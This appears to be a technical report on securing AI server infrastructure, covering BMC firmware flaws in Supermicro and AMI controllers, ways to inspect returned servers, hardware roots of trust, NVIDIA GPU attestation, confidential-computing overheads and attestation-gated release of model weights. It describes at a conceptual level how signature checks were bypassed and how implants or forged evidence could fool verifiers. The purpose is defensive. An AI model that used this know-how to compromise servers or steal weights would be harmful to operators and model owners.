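A customer can't leave altered firmware behind if the BMC installs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Supermicro's BMCs now check the signature, but in January 2025 the company disclosed that an attacker could bypass this check. Supermicro credits the discovery to Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team.

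The signature covers only certain regions of a firmware file, and a table in the file lists them. The BMC relied on this table without properly checking that it was genuine, so someone who altered the table could make a file pass the signature check even though it contained code that Supermicro had never signed.

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, September 2025) describes how Binarly, another firmware-security company, bypassed the January fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly then bypassed the next fixes too, and Supermicro released a third set in January 2026. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reviews the new code for two boards and concludes that it blocks the known attacks and any others that depend on rearranging the file.

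Ivanov's first reservation is that Supermicro kept the same signing keys, although other checks now stop anyone from reinstalling the old versions. The second is that, on one of the two boards, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier check ran in a more protected environment. An intruder who already has full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the new check.

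The flaws affected current AI hardware. Supermicro's September 2025 and January 2026 bulletins both list two motherboards that support NVIDIA's HGX B300 and HGX B200 multi-GPU systems, described in the product pages *X14DBG-LC (For SuperServer Only)* and *X14DBG-LC+ (For SuperServer Only)*. Both bulletins also list the G1SMH-G, the motherboard of the NVIDIA GH200-based server described in Supermicro's *ARS-111GL-NHR*.

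Supermicro scores all four flaws in the two bulletins at 7.2, or High. The Hacker News (2025) gave the September pair 6.6 and 6.4, both medium, while MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record for one of the January pair, also carries a score of 8.4. The scores differ partly because Supermicro assumes a network attacker who already has high privileges, while the 8.4 is based on a local attacker with none. On rented servers, the need for high privileges is less reassuring than it seems, because a customer with administrator rights on the host may be able to get them on the BMC.

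Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of any of the four flaws. In an assessment published by MITRE, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation of the September flaw that affects the GPU boards but rated its technical impact as total.

### An exploited flaw in genuine firmware

Attackers have used CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the BMC's login over the network without altering any firmware. AMI gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, and released a patch on 11 March 2025.

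That month The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of attacks. But on 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July for applying the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stopping use of the product. The deadline binds US federal civilian agencies, so private operators of GPU clusters could decide for themselves when to act.

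Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw in at least one AI server, the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU machine that HPE sells for AI training. HPE and Lenovo have released fixed firmware for their products. AMI's patch reaches a server only after the manufacturer has built it into an update, and installing the update means taking the server out of service.

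It is less clear whether CVE-2024-54085 affects NVIDIA's own servers. SecurityWeek names NVIDIA among the makers whose devices contain AMI's BMCs. An older SecurityWeek article describes hard-coded credentials in the AMI firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. Neither article shows that CVE-2024-54085 affects any DGX model.

### Inspecting a server before admission

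Suppose an operator takes back a GPU server whose last user put an implant in the BMC. The implant reports the newest firmware version number whenever it is queried. The operator wants to find the implant before the host rejoins the cluster.

The easiest inspection is a firmware inventory, which collects version numbers from the BMC, the host firmware, the network cards, the drives and the GPUs. It is good at finding machines that missed an update, but it won't find this implant, because the BMC supplies its own version number. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021. It simulated the controller's firmware upgrade and stayed installed, so an administrator could wrongly think the upgrade had removed it.

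A vulnerability scan, which checks those versions against known flaws or tests the management port directly, could flag a BMC with the AMI login bypass, but it would miss a flaw that nobody has reported yet. An X14DBG-LC running the fixed version from Supermicro's September 2025 bulletin would have passed a check against that bulletin, but the same version was vulnerable according to the January 2026 bulletin. Moore measured this effect across about 130,000 management devices on corporate networks. An attacker could take over 8.3% of them without credentials by using flaws that were already known. When Moore included the flaws he had found himself, the figure rose to 29.2% of the same devices.

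The scanner's maker also has to write a test for each flaw. Tenable's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2024-54085)* still listed one test for this flaw as in development on 22 July 2026, over a year after CISA's warning, though others may exist.

Comparison with a signed manifest is much stricter. The manufacturer publishes a signed list of firmware hashes, and the operator hashes the contents of each flash chip and compares the results with the list. Even the single bit that Eclypsium flipped would make the comparison fail. However, if software on the BMC does the reading and hashing, an implant can return the hash of a genuine image, so the operator has to read the chip by a path that the BMC doesn't control, such as a clip on the chip's pins. The manifest also covers only what the manufacturer lists, which may leave out settings. Moore describes a flaw,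 CVE-2026-65221, through which a configuration file could make a lasting change to a BMC's behaviour without altering the firmware, so the firmware's hash would still match.

Reflashing the BMC from a trusted source overwrites any implant, so the operator doesn't have to detect it first. This was IBM's remedy, and it works if the new image reaches the chip. If the operator installs the image through the BMC itself, an implant could interfere with the installation. An external programmer avoids this problem, but the operator also has to erase the stored settings and accounts. If the genuine image has an unfixed flaw, the next customer could use it to compromise the BMC again. Copying the old contents before reflashing preserves what may be the only evidence of what happened.

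A component inventory compares the parts in the server with the manufacturer's record, as in the NIST practice guide on deliveries. It can reveal a swapped network card or an extra device, but not altered firmware on a genuine part, and a counterfeit may pass if the inventory relies on the parts' own descriptions. On the internal management bus that Moore examined, the BMC requests a description from each component, and nothing authenticates the reply. Apple supplements such records with high-resolution factory images of components. Parts that hold their own keys can sign the descriptions they send.

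The reliable methods for the implant in this example are reading or rewriting the chip from outside. At 15 minutes per server, a fleet of 2,000 would take a technician 500 hours, and each server's result would be out of date as soon as it had a new user. This is the practical reason to put the outside reader permanently on the motherboard.

### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) cover the host, the BMC and other devices with firmware. They recommend three properties: protection, which allows firmware and critical settings to change only through an authenticated update; detection of corruption that occurs anyway; and recovery, the ability to restore a good copy. SoftLayer's servers failed on protection in 2018 because a customer could install an altered image, and IBM's process then neither detected the alteration nor restored the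 original.

Microsoft's Project Cerberus is one way to build this. It places a small, separate processor between a flash chip and the processor that boots from it, which may be the host's or the BMC's. Microsoft lists Cerberus, along with measured boot, among the ways it ensures the integrity of Azure's hosts.

1. When power arrives, Cerberus holds the protected processor in reset and reads the flash itself.
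2. It checks the contents against a signed manifest of permitted firmware.
3. If they match, it lets the processor start. If they don't, it can restore a good image.
4. While the machine runs, it watches the connection to the flash and blocks writes to protected regions.

It can also sign a report of its measurements for a remote verifier. An implant in the BMC's flash can't falsify this report because the BMC takes no part in producing it.

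Caliptra puts the root of trust inside the chip that needs protecting. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as an open design, which a chip maker can build into a processor, a GPU or a BMC and which outsiders can inspect. It deals with self-reporting by tying each signing key to the firmware that will use it. In simplified form:

`key = KDF(device secret, H(firmware))`

H is the hash function, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns secret input into a key. Before the firmware starts, permanent code calculates the key, issues a certificate containing the measurement, and then blocks access to the device secret. Altering the firmware changes the hash and therefore the key. The altered firmware can still sign statements, but only with a key whose certificate shows the wrong measurement.

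Outsiders can't easily tell how many deployed servers contain Caliptra. A company may support the project without using the design in a given product, and no update can add it to a chip that is already installed. A server may also have Caliptra in some chips but not others, so an operator has to ask about the processor, GPUs, network cards and BMC separately.

Either design would expose the Cloudborne alteration if it covered the BMC and, in Caliptra's case, if a verifier checked the measurement. On one of the Supermicro boards that Binarly tested, however, Binarly's unsigned code ran whether or not the BMC's root-of-trust feature was on. A separate checking chip would have the same flaw if an untrusted file determined which regions it checked. "Silicon root of trust" on a specification sheet is therefore a reason to ask which bytes the hardware verifies and where it gets the list of them.

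Neither design would have stopped the AMI attacks, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine and its hashes were correct. The BMC also has the time-of-check gap, so an intruder who stays in its working memory would not show up in the measurements.

With this hardware, the blind spot is the checking chip rather than the larger management controller. This is a considerable improvement because the chip needs no web interface or remote login and has far less code for an attacker to exploit. The operator still has to trust the chip's maker, the chip's permanent code and whoever signs the manifests.

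The operator also has to repeat these checks for every other controller in the machine. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper HGX systems have a second management controller, the HMC. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw that could let an intruder with administrator access to the BMC gain the same access to the HMC, which could lead to harms including code execution and data tampering. A clean measurement of the BMC's flash would not cover the HMC or the GPUs, so the operator needs separate evidence from them.

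## How NVIDIA GPUs prove their identity and state

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to sign evidence about themselves since the Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100. They do this in confidential computing mode, which extends a TEE on the host's processor to the GPU. This mode needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the host gives that virtual machine control of the GPU.

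NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but keeps most of the firmware and many of the specifications private. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest by recording how an H100 and its driver communicate and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

### From a fused key to a result

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for the public half.
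2. When the GPU starts, permanent code runs first and authenticates the firmware. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The driver in the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU. Both sides use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard by which hardware components authenticate each other, exchange measurements and agree on encryption keys.
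4. A verifier collects the GPU's certificate chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the certificates are still valid.
5. The verifier supplies a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
6. The verifier uses those version identifiers to download the matching reference integrity manifests, which are NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values. It checks the signatures on the manifests and compares the measurements.
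7. If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

The GPU supplies two of the five certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the other three, including the root certificate on which the others depend. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a root made by an attacker.

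The verifier looks up the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, so an old release can also pass. To exclude it, an operator has to set a minimum version in the policy or wait for NVIDIA to revoke the certificate for that version's manifest.

The SPDM session also provides keys that protect data after the check. On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the session's shared secret, 32 of them for bulk copies. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a staging buffer that the host can see. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it inside its protected memory. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from that memory and from most of the control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire register space from the host, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 fields returned nonzero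 values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do.

Gu and colleagues also found that the encryption covers the contents of the driver's commands but not their headers. Someone who controls the host can see when commands pass and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The timing of large transfers can reveal their size, and the signal that tells the driver a memory wipe has finished is unprotected. None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. However, they couldn't examine how NVIDIA's CUDA software, which carries most of the user's data, protects its transfers, because it is closed-source.

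### Who checks the evidence

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes two kinds of verifier. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives the evidence over the internet and returns a signed token. Customers can instead run a local verifier themselves.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include an overall pass or fail result, the nonce, and the status of the manifests' certificates. The relying party should check both the nonce and the overall result.

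NVIDIA recommends its remote service on a page titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* and reports that the service runs in an attested enclave. A local verifier removes the live call to NVIDIA's verifier but still depends on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service includes a local GPU verifier, which Intel says still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. A customer who runs a local verifier must therefore trust the reference values in NVIDIA's manifests, but doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's servers to do the comparison correctly.

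Red Hat's attestation software for OpenShift sends GPU evidence to NRAS in its strict default profile and requires no GPU reference values from the operator. In RFC 9334's terms, NVIDIA is then the GPU's endorser, reference value provider and verifier, and the operator decides only what to do with the result.

### Tying a GPU to its virtual machine

A GPU can pass every check while an attacker controls the virtual machine that uses it. The virtual machine holds the session keys and handles weights and prompts before they are encrypted for the GPU. It also runs the GPU's driver. NVIDIA's manifest service publishes reference values labelled "driver", but *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the security firm CENSUS, explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it. The GPU's report therefore doesn't verify the driver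 itself, and a malicious driver could tamper with the setup of the SPDM session.

Evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side. The virtual machine's software also controls whether the GPU check runs and when the ready state is set, so only a measurement of that software can show that it didn't skip the check. CPU evidence describes the virtual machine but not the GPU, so if it were the only evidence checked, an approved virtual machine could send the weights to a GPU with its protection turned off.

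Checking both the CPU and the GPU doesn't prove that they are in the same server. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, describe a combined token from Intel's attestation service that contains separate CPU and GPU tokens, so the customer doesn't have to deal with two services. But the combined token shows only that both checks passed. A malicious virtual machine could submit a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

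*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU report in the user-data field of the CPU's quote. The field holds 64 bytes, so it presumably contains only a hash of the report. The quote's signature then covers both the virtual machine's measurements and the GPU evidence, so nobody can swap in another GPU report afterwards. However, the processor signs whatever data the virtual machine supplies, without checking which GPU it came from.

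The link between the CPU evidence and the GPU report depends on the virtual machine's software. If the CPU evidence shows approved software, and that software always requests the report from the GPU attached to it, the verifier has good reason to believe that the two belong together. That reason disappears if an attacker can forge the CPU evidence, a weakness that TEE.fail exploited.

A set of standards called trusted I/O will provide a hardware link by letting the processor's security software authenticate a device before the device may directly access a confidential virtual machine's memory. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to support it, but according to the release notes they cite for NVIDIA's driver version 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for the necessary link encryption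 and device authentication in February 2026, and more is planned.

### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested the whole procedure in April 2025 on preview machines in Google Cloud, with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. The CPU and GPU checks each worked as expected. Intel's combined check did not work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS combined the two checks by hand.

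The client sent the virtual machine a nonce. The virtual machine created a key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its TDX quote. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the other end used the same certificate, and requested the GPU's evidence over that connection. The GPU token therefore came from the virtual machine that had produced the quote. Once NVIDIA's service and the client's own policy had accepted the token, the client uploaded its workload over the same connection. The virtual machine generated the nonce for the GPU itself, so the client had to trust the virtual machine's software to ensure that the GPU evidence was recent.

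Besides the unmeasured driver, CENSUS reported that the GPU's ready state doesn't appear in the attestation report, so a remote verifier can't confirm it from the signed evidence. CENSUS could reproduce some of the CPU measurements exactly, but Google hadn't published the source code of the virtual machine's firmware, and Intel provided no way to rebuild its TDX module and compare the hash. A match with a published value shows only that a customer has the same code as everyone else, so the code could still be harmful.

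CENSUS also found what it described as a non-malicious bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises customers to compare the values in the service's token with those in the original quote. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could also produce a valid signature on an altered quote, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

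A newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine's operating system, so an operator who stays on the recommended version may have to wait for security fixes. CENSUS was using early-access machines, and Google and NVIDIA may have fixed the crash since. The limits on inspecting the firmware are harder to fix, because customers can't remove them without the vendors' source code.

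### Eight GPUs, a rack and a cluster

Large models need several GPUs, and the GPUs in a server usually exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, without passing it through the host's processor. The three generations protect different amounts of this traffic.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected area, according to NVIDIA |
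| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Protected across 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA |
| Data in GPU memory | Behind a firewall, unencrypted | Behind a firewall; encryption unconfirmed | Protected, according to NVIDIA; method unconfirmed |
| Network cards and traffic between nodes | Outside | Outside | Outside; separate encryption available |
| Status | Shipping | Shipping | Hardware in production; rack-wide protection announced |

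Hopper's first confidential-computing software allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode called Protected PCIe lets one virtual machine use several, but it encrypts only the PCIe links between the GPUs and the host. NVIDIA left the direct NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted for speed, so anyone who could tap those links or the switches between them could read or alter the data the GPUs exchange. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes a secure alternative, which is to send this traffic through the host and give up the benefit of a direct connection.

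Blackwell's NVLink encryption is already available, and a benchmark described below ran with it on. Each of the eight GPUs has its own identity key, so the verifier needs a valid report from every GPU assigned to the virtual machine. If it accepts seven valid reports without checking for the eighth, the remaining GPU could be in any state and still receive part of the model. The NVLink switches also run firmware, and a listing from the IETF shows that NVIDIA's manifest service includes reference values for switches. Surrounding software can also lag behind the hardware. In May 2026, for example, Red Hat's confidential containers could use only one GPU each.

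Published descriptions disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, says confidential computing mode extends memory encryption to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100's memory is unencrypted and that Blackwell adds encryption. Gu and colleagues, who give the most detailed account of the H100, explain that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on it, and that the firewall keeps the host out. The difference matters mainly if an attacker opens the chip package and probes the memory inside, which NVIDIA says the mode is not meant to resist.

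NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area covering a Rubin rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them, which NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack is entering production and lists cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure. Neither fact shows that a customer can already rent a rack with the full protection switched on. In May 2026 Red Hat still described protection on Rubin as a future feature, and Hopper gained multi-GPU support only after its first confidential computing release. An operator buying Rubin for this feature should ask for a working attestation of all 72 GPUs before relying on it.

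NVIDIA's stated protection also ends at the rack. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative says it covers the CPU, the GPU and the NVLink domain. Racks connect to one another over InfiniBand or Ethernet, through network cards and BlueField processors, which are network devices with their own onboard computers. These devices need their own checks. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes certificates for BlueField-3 that contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. A genuine network card still handles whatever the host sends it, so the sender also has to encrypt the data. NVIDIA sells this encryption as a separate layer, DOCA, which runs at up to 800 gigabits per second according to Tech Edition.

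A training job spread over many nodes therefore needs attestation of every node and encrypted connections between nodes that are tied to the attestation results. *C8s* combines each node's CPU and GPU evidence in one report and encrypts connections this way. But confidential computing mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and a network card, which fast training clusters rely on, so data sent between GPUs on different nodes has to pass through the host processors at both ends.

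### What the protection costs

NVIDIA claimed in 2026 that protected inference runs at up to 98% of unprotected performance. Its published test used one model, Qwen3.5-397B, on an HGX B300 server with the SGLang serving software. NVIDIA varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used two prompt lengths, 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, with 1,024 tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

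Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by more than 2% in twelve of the fourteen configurations. The largest drop came with 128 simultaneous requests and short prompts, where each output token also took about 8% longer. "Up to 98%" of normal throughput is therefore close to the best case, and the average across the fourteen configurations is about 96%. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements, but its results table omits that delay.

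Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai rather than NVIDIA, ran more varied tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With well-configured software and long outputs, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. These figures are close to NVIDIA's, but the study also shows that performance depends heavily on the configuration.

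| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, patched SGLang, varying number of requests | Under 1% lower throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, 256-token outputs | 14% lower throughput |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one GPU, vLLM submitting each operation separately | 48% lower throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 13% longer per step |
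| Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic, eight GPUs | 24% longer per step |

Encryption arithmetic accounts for little of the loss on a single GPU. The processor sends the GPU its work in many small submissions, and confidential computing mode raised the cost of each from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, vLLM, another widely used serving program, made about 185 submissions for each step of output. At roughly 12.3 microseconds each, the extra time is

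`185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.3 ms`

on a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the submissions removes most of this cost. Another large loss in unpatched SGLang occurs because the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the processor, and a software patch lets the two overlap again.

Using several GPUs adds further overhead that software can reduce but not eliminate. NVLink encryption lowered the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18%, depending on the method. Training slows down more than inference because it exchanges a great deal of data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's summary figure of 10–13% overhead for training excludes their 8-bit run. At 13%, a 30-day training run would take about 34 days.

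NVIDIA's test didn't include training, and Asad and Grunseid trained only within one server, so neither study measured the overhead of confidential training across nodes. It could be much higher. Without direct transfers to the network card, data must use the encrypted path between the GPU and the processor, which reached about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) per second on a B200, a tenth of the network speed NVIDIA advertises for DOCA.

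### After the start-up check

NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event" and correctly notes that it adds no delay to individual requests. However, checking only at startup leaves a time-of-check gap that lasts as long as the workload runs.

Suppose an inference server passes attestation on 1 June, and on 10 June NVIDIA revokes the manifest for its GPU firmware because of a serious flaw. If the server is attested only at startup and next restarts on 15 July, it handles prompts for 35 days on firmware known to be unsafe. With a daily check, the verifier would reject the server within about a day, as long as it fetched fresh revocation data each time.

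Yeluri and colleagues leave the frequency of attestation to policy and allow checks while the workload runs. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* does this with a new nonce in each round. Repeated attestation catches a server that has restarted with the GPU's protection turned off. It adds less protection against someone who swaps the GPU mid-job, because the replacement wouldn't have the session keys and couldn't decrypt the driver's commands.

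As with TPM quotes, checking the GPU's report more often does little against an intruder who exploits a bug in running software. The firmware hashes in the report stay the same, and the report doesn't cover the programs that the virtual machine sends to the GPU after start-up.

CENSUS recommends checking the driver with Linux's IMA or a similar tool inside the virtual machine. TDX has registers that software can extend after boot, so later CPU evidence can include the results. But these checks miss code that an attacker injects directly into a running program, because it never appears as a new file. Operators also have fewer ways to monitor the GPU, because confidential computing mode disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools so they can't leak protected data.

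Scheduled restarts clear the GPU, create new session keys and repeat the whole attestation. They also interrupt service, although sending the weights over the encrypted link may not be the main delay. At 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, 400 gigabytes of weights would take about five seconds to reach eight GPUs in parallel, not counting the time to read them from disk and prepare the serving software. If an intruder got in through a bug in the approved software, they can use it again after the restart.

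## Releasing model weights only to verified machines

A bank that wants to use a proprietary AI model on customer records may insist on running it in its own data centre. The developer must then send its weights to machines that the bank's administrators control. Those machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, because computing on encrypted numbers isn't yet practical for large models. The developer therefore sends the weights encrypted and withholds the decryption key until the machine passes attestation, an arrangement called key release.

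NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, is meant to resolve distrust among three parties. The model owner worries that the hardware operator will copy the weights, the operator worries that the model owner's software will attack the hosts, and the data owner worries about both of them.

The architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes workloads inside TEEs. Kubernetes groups packaged programs, called containers, into pods. Pods on the same node normally share the host's operating-system kernel, so an administrator of the host can read their memory. Confidential Containers instead runs each pod in its own small confidential virtual machine, called the guest, without requiring the developer to rewrite the application.

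### From encrypted weights to a running model

To prepare for the exchange in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer builds and signs a workload image (the container holding the serving software), encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which machines may receive the key. The bank, as platform operator, prepares the cluster, its firmware and its GPU nodes. The encrypted weights can sit on the bank's ordinary storage because they are useless without the key. Once Kubernetes has assigned the pod to a suitable node, the exchange goes as follows.

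1. The node starts the pod inside a measured confidential virtual machine. The guest downloads and unpacks the container image within its own encrypted memory, out of the host's reach.
2. The Confidential Data Hub, a program in the guest that handles secrets, requests the model key from the key broker, a service outside the guest that controls access to keys.
3. The Attestation Agent, another program in the guest, obtains a nonce and collects evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest, workload, runtime policy and identity.
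4. The key broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with the reference values and the policy. The attestation service may pass the GPU evidence on to NVIDIA's remote verifier.
5. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, and the agent uses it to request the specific key.
6. The broker fetches the key from its store and sends it over a secure channel to the Data Hub, which gives it to the serving software.
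7. The serving software decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU through the encrypted session and starts accepting prompts.

In RFC 9334's terms, the attestation service is the verifier and the key broker is the relying party. The broker does not release a key just because Kubernetes scheduled the pod, so a bank administrator with full control of the cluster cannot obtain one just by starting pods.

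### Who approves the reference values

A key broker's decision is only as good as the values it compares measurements against, and several parties contribute to those values. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns an owner to most of the measured items.

| Item checked | Party that produces or controls it |
|---|---|
| Workload image | Model provider, which builds and signs it |
| Guest image | Supplier of the confidential-computing software |
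| Node firmware and GPU mode | Platform operator |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA, which publishes the reference values |
| Runtime policy, which limits what the host can make the guest do | No single party named |

NVIDIA is less clear about who has final authority over the reference values. In its key-release flow, the software supplier and the platform operator register these values, including those for the workload image. In its trust model, the model provider defines the approved measurements, and a "key-release authority" owns the reference values and the verifier's policy. These accounts are compatible if registering a value means proposing it, after which the model provider approves it and the authority puts it into force. But NVIDIA doesn't explicitly describe that approval step.

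The step matters because the architecture is supposed to keep the weights from the platform operator. If the bank could register a new guest image without the developer's consent, it could approve one that writes the decrypted weights to disk. Every check would then pass, and the broker would deliver the key. The developer should therefore require its own signature on each change to the reference values.

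The developer also has to decide who runs the key-release authority. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for ordinary confidential virtual machines allows the software supplier to run it, and the developer could also do so. If the bank ran it, the developer would again have to trust the bank's administrators.

### One mismatch withholds the key

Suppose the developer's policy sets four conditions for a server, besides a fresh nonce and valid signatures. The bank starts a pod, and the broker receives the pod's evidence.

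| Check | Policy requires | Server reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Version 2.4 or later, debugging off | Version 2.4, debugging off | Pass |
| Guest image | Hash starting 7c1e | Hash starting b940 | Fail |
| GPU mode | Confidential computing on, approved firmware | On, approved | Pass |
| Workload identity | Developer's signature, hash starting 52fa | Signed, 52fa | Pass |

The policy joins the conditions with AND:

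`release = firmware AND guest AND GPU mode AND workload AND fresh nonce AND valid signatures`

One false term makes the whole expression false, so the broker withholds the key. The bank sees the pod start normally, but the model never responds because the serving software can't read the weights.

In this example, the bank's platform team had added its standard monitoring agent to the guest image. The agent may be harmless, or it may read the memory where the weights are decrypted, and the hash doesn't show which. The bank can remove the agent, or ask the developer to review the new image and approve its hash.

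If the guest fails its check, passes on the other rows give little assurance, because the verifier relies on approved guest software to request the report from the GPU that is actually attached and to set that GPU's ready state correctly. A policy that scored each check separately and released the key for three passes out of four would therefore be much weaker than it looks.

### What the key broker can't prevent

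NVIDIA lists the threats the architecture doesn't cover, and some of them endanger the bank rather than the developer. The developer defines what is approved, so a malicious workload image from the developer would pass attestation and receive every prompt. Non-malicious serving software can also expose prompts by logging them, because logs normally leave the guest for storage that more people can read.

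The bank runs the network, so it can defend itself by blocking the pod from connecting to any address it hasn't approved. For regulated data, NVIDIA suggests the parties may also need source-code review, an outside audit or evidence that the image matches its source. Network rules work well against bulk copying but less well against small leaks. For example, the guest needs an encrypted connection to the key broker, and if the developer runs the broker, the bank can't see what passes through that connection.

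A flaw in the serving code endangers the developer more. The bank's staff send inputs to the model all day, so they have many chances to try a malformed request that takes over the program. An attacker who succeeds gains access to the guest, which holds the decrypted weights, and the measurements still match. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the serving software small and updating it quickly, but each update needs a new approved hash.

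A compromised administrator at the key-release authority is worse, because the attacker doesn't need a flaw in any machine. The administrator can add the hash of a hostile image to the approved list or weaken the policy, and the broker will then release the key to the attacker through the normal procedure. NVIDIA trusts this authority to enforce the policy and audit correctly. An audit log might reveal the change, but only after the attacker has the weights.

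Side channels are indirect signals, such as the timing of operations or patterns of memory access, that may let an observer infer protected data. Extracting a whole large model this way would presumably be slow, but an attacker who learned the short decryption key could take the encrypted file and decrypt all of it. The exclusion of physical attacks is the most awkward one for this use because the bank, the party the developer most wants to keep from getting the weights, owns the building and the servers and can take its time opening the machines. The TEE.fail attacks extracted attestation keys from hardware, and a broker can't distinguish evidence forged with such a key from genuine evidence.

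The architecture also doesn't protect against denial of service. The bank can delete the pod, block its network or refuse to schedule it, which costs the developer some business but doesn't expose the weights. Newly started pods can't get the key if the key broker is unreachable, so a bank that relies on the model needs the broker to be available whenever it restarts a server.

### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

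A year earlier, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, an AI security company, had addressed the same problem in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper describes three parties: the model owner, the data owner and a service provider that supplies the computers, usually a cloud company. It treats protecting the weights and protecting the prompts as independent goals, so a system may do either or both.

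To prepare a model, its owner encrypts the weights and architecture under a key held in a key management system (KMS), a service that uses keys on request without handing them out. The usual method is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and another encrypts that key:

`stored weights = Enc(DEK, weights)`

`wrapped key = Enc(KEK, DEK)`

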